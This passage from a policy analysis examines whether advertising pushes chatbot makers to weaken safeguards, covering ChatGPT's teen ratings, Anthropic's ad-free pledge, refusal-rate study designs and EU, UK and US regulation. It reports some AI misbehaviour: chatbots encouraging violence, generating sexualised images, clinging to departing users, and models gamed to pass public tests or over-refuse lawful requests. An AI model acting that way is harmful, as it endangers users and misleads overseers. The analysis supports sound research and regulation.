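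The stricter rules didn't work as well as promised. The child-safety group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk in October, after it failed in five areas (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026). The group typically tests with accounts modelled on teenagers, a method it described to the US Senate (Common Sense Media, 2025). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reported that promised guardrails weren't working.

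This order of events fits poorly with the advertising hypothesis. OpenAI planned its boldest loosening, allowing erotica, before ChatGPT had ads and dropped the plan soon after they arrived, though it may already have been preparing its ad business when it announced the plan. The brand-safety effect could explain the reversal, but the reported objections came from staff, advisers and investors, not advertisers, and OpenAI also faced wrongful-death lawsuits. The teen rules are an even weaker test of the hypothesis, since minors see no ads in ChatGPT.

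### Anthropic's promise to stay ad-free

Anthropic has made its revenue model part of its case for Claude. In *Claude is a space to think*, it promises that users won't see sponsored links beside their conversations, and that advertisers won't influence Claude's answers or place products in them.

Anthropic's main argument is that advertising gives an assistant conflicting aims. If someone mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads can explore stress, habits and other causes, while one with ads also has a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic adds that users reveal more in a chat than in a search, and that developers don't yet understand well how the goals they set for a model affect its behaviour.

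Anthropic objects even to ads that stay separate from the answers, because they would give it a reason to maximise how long people spend with Claude and how often they return. It notes that the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic also needs subscribers to keep coming back, but it has less reason than an ad-funded company to prolong each visit. Anthropic expects ad incentives to spread once a company builds them into its revenue targets. OpenAI widened its ad programme during 2026, which partly fits that forecast.

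The pledge is a business decision that Anthropic can reverse. Anthropic says it would openly explain its reasons if it had to revisit the approach, and accepts that other companies might reasonably choose differently. It also gains from the contrast with rivals that sell ads. The pledge covers only advertising, so Anthropic could keep it while letting Claude answer harmful requests it now refuses.

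Claude's good results therefore don't show that the absence of ads made it strict. Anthropic also earns money from businesses, which in Tsoy's model pay more for a safer product, especially when they compete with one another. Selling to businesses can't be the whole explanation either, because Mistral does so too and got an F for current harms.

### Why so few companies can't settle it

Each explanation predicts which products should be loosest, and each has exceptions.

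| Explanation | Expected to be loosest | Fits | Doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue | Meta AI, Grok, My AI | Meta AI helped in 97% of responses about violence | My AI mostly refused, and Perplexity always helped |
| Reliance on engagement | Companion apps, Meta AI, Grok, My AI | Character.AI encouraged violence | My AI mostly refused |
| A single controlling owner | Meta AI, Grok | Meta and xAI got poor grades for current harms | Mistral has no such owner and did as badly as xAI |
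| Weak competitive position | Grok, Meta AI, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Mistral | All five did badly in a test or an index | Claude also trails ChatGPT in users |

Competitive position fits the most cases, partly because nearly every chatbot trails ChatGPT. Meta AI and Grok appear in all four rows, so their failures don't show which explanation is right. To test the explanations separately, researchers would need products that differ in only one respect, such as an ad-funded chatbot from a market leader with no social network and no dominant owner. Most of the useful combinations don't exist because there are only about ten large products.

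Choosing cases from scandals also makes ad-funded products look worse, even if they fail no more often than others. Reporters and prosecutors looked closely at Grok and Meta AI because something had gone wrong. Both belong to famous social networks, where a failure reaches many people and draws attention quickly. A small subscription app could have looser rules for years before anyone tested it.

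Outsiders also know much more about some companies' internal rules than others'. Meta's rulebook leaked and a court released its staff's messages, while former employees described xAI's decisions. Comparable documents from other companies might look just as bad, or they might show staff winning the arguments that Meta's staff lost.

### Two tests that could separate ads from the rest

ChatGPT allows a cleaner comparison because users on its Free tier can accept ads or opt out. Researchers could send identical harmful prompts to adult Free accounts with the same model, settings and location, half with ads and half without, and count how often the chatbot complies. Comparing Free with Plus would confuse the effect of ads with that of the better models that paying users may get.

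The number of prompts needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two compliance rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 5% compliance from 7%, researchers would need

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0475 + 0.0651)}{0.0004} \approx 2{,}200$$

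With 2,200 prompts per group, researchers would expect about 110 harmful replies in one group (5%) and 154 in the other (7%). They would need about 8,100 prompts per group to tell 5% from 6%, but only 140 to tell 5% from 15%. The formula assumes independent prompts, so the set has to be varied. Sending one prompt a hundred times reveals little about how the chatbot handles other requests.

A difference between the groups would be strong evidence that ads change how OpenAI treats an account. But finding no difference wouldn't rule out an effect of advertising. If OpenAI loosened the safeguards on a shared model to attract a larger audience for ads, both groups would get the looser model.

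Researchers could also measure compliance before and after ads launch, both in countries that get them and in countries that don't. Suppose compliance rises from 5% to 7% in countries with ads, and from 5% to 6% over the same months in countries without them. The one-point rise without ads presumably comes from model updates, so ads would account for one point of the two-point rise in the other countries. This design needs more data because it compares two changes. To detect a two-point effect of ads at these rates, researchers would need about 4,100 prompts in each of the four groups.

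ChatGPT already carries ads in dozens of countries, where it is too late to collect data from before the ads began. Google's AI summaries offered a similar chance for a before-and-after comparison when ads spread to eleven more countries during 2025. Comparing countries would also miss the change if OpenAI released a model with looser safeguards everywhere at once. Researchers could look for such a change by running the same prompts every month on ChatGPT and on rivals without ads, though any gap that opened up could have other causes.

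The prompts should include conversations as well as single requests. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, failures over diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, and this happened with more than 80% of the chatbots.

Measuring only refusals could also miss a change that raises engagement. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested how chatbots respond when a suicidal user turns down a referral to human help. Across 17 chatbots, those that gave up on referrals sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80). A company could shift its chatbot this way without making it comply with more harmful requests.

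No published study seems to have run either test. Both of these projects accessed the models through programming interfaces, which carry no ads. The audit of ChatGPT's ads by Friedler and colleagues ran far more conversations than either test would need, but it examined who saw ads and did not test what the model refused.

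## Laws and company rules that change the incentive

Lawmakers can make loosening a safeguard less profitable even if they don't know whether advertising, engagement or growth led a company to loosen it. They can raise the company's costs or reduce its gains. Companies can also keep staff responsible for revenue out of decisions about safeguards, or find sources of revenue other than advertisers.

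### Risk assessments and fines in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, and take steps to reduce them. They must also undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

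The first fine came in late 2025, when the Commission ordered X to pay €120 million, mainly because its blue checkmarks could mislead users. That was about 7% of X's ad revenue for the year. X is asking an EU court to annul the fine, and the US government backed X's case in September 2026, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

Larger fines on shopping sites followed, though none of these fines concerned a chatbot. The Commission fined Temu €200 million and then accepted its plan to comply (Euronews, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026). In July it fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to police sales of unsafe or illegal products (Chávarri, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*, 2026).

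Companies write their own risk assessments, so they can leave out anything awkward. Vergnolle found that X did this with Grok for three years. The European Commission has started to challenge weak assessments. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), the Commission faulted Temu for describing the risks of online shopping in general instead of those of its own service. In its preliminary findings on Meta's scam ads, the Commission said the risk had stayed largely unchanged over four annual reports. A company can therefore file poor assessments for years before it pays any penalty.

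The Commission has also begun to use the DSA against designs that hold people's attention. It has issued preliminary findings about endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, and about the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's feed, described in the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The DSA's duties don't depend on who pays for a service, so they could also restrain a subscription product, although a companion app with five million European users is too small for the strictest rules.

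The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, so it will have to meet the duties for such services under the Digital Services Act (DSA) by January 2027. OpenAI must cover its ad system in its risk assessment and publish a searchable record of its ads, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). It is less clear whether the duties extend to ordinary chats that don't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think one could argue that the chat function is a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to assess. If regulators agree, researchers could ask OpenAI for refusal rates in accounts with and without ads.

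Critics of laws like the DSA worry that companies will remove lawful speech because they risk a large fine for leaving up too much and usually no penalty for removing too much. The DSA partly addresses this by giving users the right to challenge removals, and Meta has promised to make such complaints easier, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*. This right helps less with chatbots, because when a chatbot refuses a lawful request, there is no post to restore, and the user will probably just rephrase the question or give up.

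### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023 and should be fully in force by mid-2027 (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). Services where users share content must protect everyone from illegal material and under-18s from harmful material. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

Ofcom has struggled to collect its fines. By October 2026 it had issued 31 fines against 11 companies, for a total of more than £7 million, but only two companies had paid, and their fines came to £135,000. These figures come from *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee from Ofcom's online safety director (Griffiths, 2026). Most of the early cases involved small services based abroad. Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, since they usually have British assets that courts can seize.

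Ofcom can ask a court to block a service or cut off its income if the service is still breaking the rules, but an unpaid fine alone isn't enough. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent temporary action itself. Grok produced millions of sexualised images in 11 days, so a court order could easily come too late. But a regulator acting on early evidence might also shut down lawful uses.

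Ofcom can get companies to make some changes without fining them. According to The News International, X agreed to targets for reviewing reports of suspect content faster and met them. But the Online Safety Act's coverage of standalone chatbots is limited, so companies can avoid some of its requirements.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The EU has gone further for one kind of content, with a ban that requires safeguards in the AI system itself. The European Parliament approved the ban by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *AI Act*. The ban entered into force in July 2026 and began to apply on December 2.

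A new ban in the AI Act, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), forbids AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A company breaks the rule if its system is meant to produce such material, or if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Those safeguards must also correct reported misuse, so xAI would have found it hard to ignore months of complaints about Grok under this rule.

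The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000, which it might treat as a business expense. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge the ban, but this shows that it needs active enforcement.

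The ban may also miss many of Grok's pictures, because they showed women in bikinis, which a regulator might not count as showing "intimate parts". It could block lawful uses too. A model can't easily verify consent, so a cautious company may refuse to edit any revealing photo, including one the user took of themselves. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule when it hadn't yet enforced the existing ones against X.

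### Lawsuits in the United States

American states have mostly relied on consumer-protection law, which punishes companies for misleading or unfair conduct. New Mexico won $375 million from Meta this way, and Virginia and Oregon are using the same approach against Grok's owner. Penalties per violation, like Taiwan's fines for each scam ad, give a company a reason to stop even part of the harm.

These cases are easiest to win when a company has made a false promise. A company that openly sells a "Spicy" mode is harder to accuse of deception than one that advertises strict safety and doesn't deliver it, so companies may respond to the law by promising less. States can argue that a product is unfair even if the company didn't lie about it, but they then have to persuade a court that the design itself was wrong.

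People harmed by a chatbot can also sue for damages. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which is why victims of abusive posts rarely win against a social network. A chatbot writes its own replies, so a victim can argue that this protection doesn't apply. The company can answer that the user supplied the request and, in Grok's case, the original photo. Lawyers disagree about how much AI output Section 230 covers.

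Liability would give a company a financial reason to prevent harm to people who never used its product, such as the person in a fake nude, but only if enough of them sue. Suppose loosening an image tool's safeguards would earn a company $20 million and cause $50 million of harm. If victims recover only a tenth of their losses, the company pays $5 million and comes out $15 million ahead. Damages would have to be four times as high to cancel the gain.

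Raising damages that far would also make mistakes more expensive, so companies might refuse questions about medicine, law or suicide that they could have answered well, and people would not be able to sue over those refusals. Small developers might leave the market, because one verdict could bankrupt them.

### Limits on ads and disclosure of sponsors

Lawmakers can also reduce what a company earns from a chat. The DSA forbids platforms from using profiling to target ads at people they know are minors, and from targeting ads at anyone based on sensitive data such as health or religion. Both rules apply to "online platforms", and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so the rules may not cover it. OpenAI says, however, that it shows no ads to minors.

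A ban on using chats to target ads would make some conversations much less valuable to AI companies. In the earlier example about hiking boots, it would turn Meta's profit of 3.7 cents into a loss of 3 cents. But it would hardly change the value of romantic role-play, the kind of conversation that worries parents most. The ban would also leave less money to fund free access.

A ban on all ads to minors has a similar gap. A company would earn nothing directly from a teenager's chats, but it could still want the teenager as a customer at 18. The ban also works only if the company knows who is a minor, and a strict age check means asking adults for identification too.

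EU consumer law already requires companies to disclose paid rankings in their search results, and this seems to cover a chatbot that ranks products for money. But disclosure does little when payment has changed the tone of a whole reply, and it doesn't affect what the chatbot refuses.

### Why taxing ads can weaken moderation

Madio and Quinn found that, in their model, a tax on ad revenue makes an ad-funded platform moderate content less strictly, so taxing advertising may not solve the problem even if advertising causes it.

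Stricter moderation makes ads easier to sell because brands feel safer. The tax takes part of what the platform earns from each sale, so moderation brings in less money but costs as much as before. If $f$ is the tax on each ad, the platform's best level of strictness is

$$m^* = \frac{k\,(ru - k - f)}{2c(1+\gamma r) - k^2} \qquad \text{where } k = \lambda - r\phi$$

As before, $\lambda$ is the damage to brands, $\phi$ is users' taste for unsafe content, $r$ is what an advertiser earns per user, $u$ is the value of safe content to users, $\gamma$ is how much ads annoy them, and $c$ is the cost of moderating. The term $k$ is the brand-safety effect minus the loss of users who like unsafe content. If $k$ is positive, a higher tax lowers $m^*$. If $k$ is zero or negative, the platform doesn't moderate, with or without the tax.

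The table applies the model to the earlier example, in which moderation is cheap ($c = 0.2$), brands are fairly wary of unsafe content ($\lambda = 0.5$) and users slightly like it ($\phi = 0.05$). The two taxes raise about the same amount.

| Policy | Strictness | Ad price | Advertisers, as share of potential | Users, as share of potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 0.28 | 19% | 83% |
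| Tax of 0.05 per ad | 37% | 0.29 | 16% | 85% |
| Tax of 0.01 per user | 44% | 0.28 | 19% | 83% |
| Law requiring 60% strictness | 60% | 0.31 | 22% | 81% |

Taxing a platform on its users instead of its ads usually makes its content rules stricter. Each user adds to the tax bill, so the platform gives more weight to advertisers, who want unsafe content removed. The exception is when users strongly dislike such content (in this example, when $\phi$ is below about −0.10), because stricter rules would then attract more users and increase the tax. A tax per user also gives a chatbot company a reason to shrink its free tier.

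The effect of the ad tax depends on what the platform can deduct. If the government taxed profits and let the platform deduct its moderation costs, the tax would reduce the gain and the cost of strictness in the same proportion, so the best level of strictness would stay at 43%.

Madio and Quinn also examined a law that forces a platform to moderate more than it would choose to. The platform charges advertisers more for the safer space, but the added safety is worth more to them than the price increase, so more of them buy ads. Users see more ads and lose some content they liked. In the example, the platform loses about 3% of its users and 5% of its profit. User numbers rise only if people dislike unsafe content enough to put up with the extra ads, which again means a $\phi$ below about −0.10.

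That is a real objection to mandates, but the model behind it doesn't count the harm to people shown in fake nudes. A law against those images could therefore be worthwhile even if it drove users away from an image generator. A chatbot company might also resist a mandate harder than a social network would. Brands worry less about private chats, so stricter rules would attract fewer new advertisers to offset the loss of users.

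### Separating decisions inside a company

Newspapers traditionally keep advertising staff out of editorial decisions. An AI company could do the same by barring staff with revenue targets from decisions about what its model refuses. A similar policy at Meta might have kept ad-growth staff out of decisions about closing accounts that broke its rules.

OpenAI has separated the software that picks ads from the model that writes answers, but the same staff could still work on both. None of the large AI companies seems to have published a rule that keeps its ad team out of discussions about refusals.

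| Measure | Companies that have adopted it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Ad system separate from the answering model | OpenAI | Where ads appear, but not whether revenue goals affect training |
| Power to stop a launch over bad behaviour | OpenAI, which promised this after the GPT-4o episode | Very little, because stopped launches rarely become public |
| Outside audits | Meta, X and Google for their largest services under the DSA, with OpenAI to follow | The published reports, which companies can redact |
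| Published system prompts | xAI and Anthropic | Whether the wording has changed, but not the training |
| Refusal rates on safety tests | OpenAI and Anthropic, when they release models | The totals, but often not the prompts behind them |

Published prompts have already proved useful, since Virginia quotes Grok's in its lawsuit. But companies can publish some prompts and withhold others. The Washington Post had to extract the instructions for the companion Ani from the code of Grok's website. Publishing a prompt also helps people who want to get around it.

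Refusal data would be more informative if companies ran the same tests every month and reported separate results for accounts with and without ads. They should also report how often the model refuses harmless requests. Otherwise, a safety team judged only on harmful replies could improve its score by making the model refuse almost everything. If all the test prompts were public, a company could train its model to pass them, so an outside auditor would have to keep some of them secret. Under the DSA, the audited company pays its auditor, which may make the auditor reluctant to criticize it harshly.

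A safety team needs authority as well as independence. Staff at Meta pushed for parental controls on its chatbots but lost the argument. If they had had the formal power to stop the launch, someone would have had to overrule them openly. That might not have changed the outcome, because Meta and Grok's owner are each controlled by one person who can replace anyone who says no. Outside rules therefore matter most at companies controlled this way.

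### Subscriptions and public AI

A company that drops ads no longer has advertisers to please or ad views to maximise. Anthropic sells Claude without ads. But companies that sell subscriptions still have a reason to keep users engaged, as Replika's and Character.ai's clingy replies when users say goodbye suggest. Subscriptions also exclude people who can't pay, which is why consumers in Ji and colleagues' example did better with a moderate cap on ads than with a complete ban.

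ChatGPT's ads bring in about a dollar a year per user, so OpenAI could currently replace that revenue by charging subscribers slightly more. This will get harder if ad revenue grows and OpenAI comes to rely on it to pay for computing power and salaries.

Governments could also pay for a chatbot directly. In September 2025, publicly funded Swiss universities released Apertus, an open language model that anyone can download and run. Offering a free service to the public costs more than releasing a model. If an answer costs 0.3 cents to compute and each user asks ten questions a day, the service would cost about $11 per user per year. For ten million users, that is about $110 million a year, not counting training, staff or safety work.

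A publicly funded chatbot would have no advertisers or shareholders, but its managers would still have to defend their budget by showing that people used it. It would also have to compete with commercial models that are probably more capable, and people who found it too strict could switch to those. Political pressure is the more serious worry, because the government would be paying for a system that answers questions about the government, and a minister who disliked the answers could press for changes to the safeguards. Public broadcasters face the same problem, and some countries protect them with independent boards and funding fixed for several years. A public AI service would need similar protection before its users had good reason to trust it on politics.
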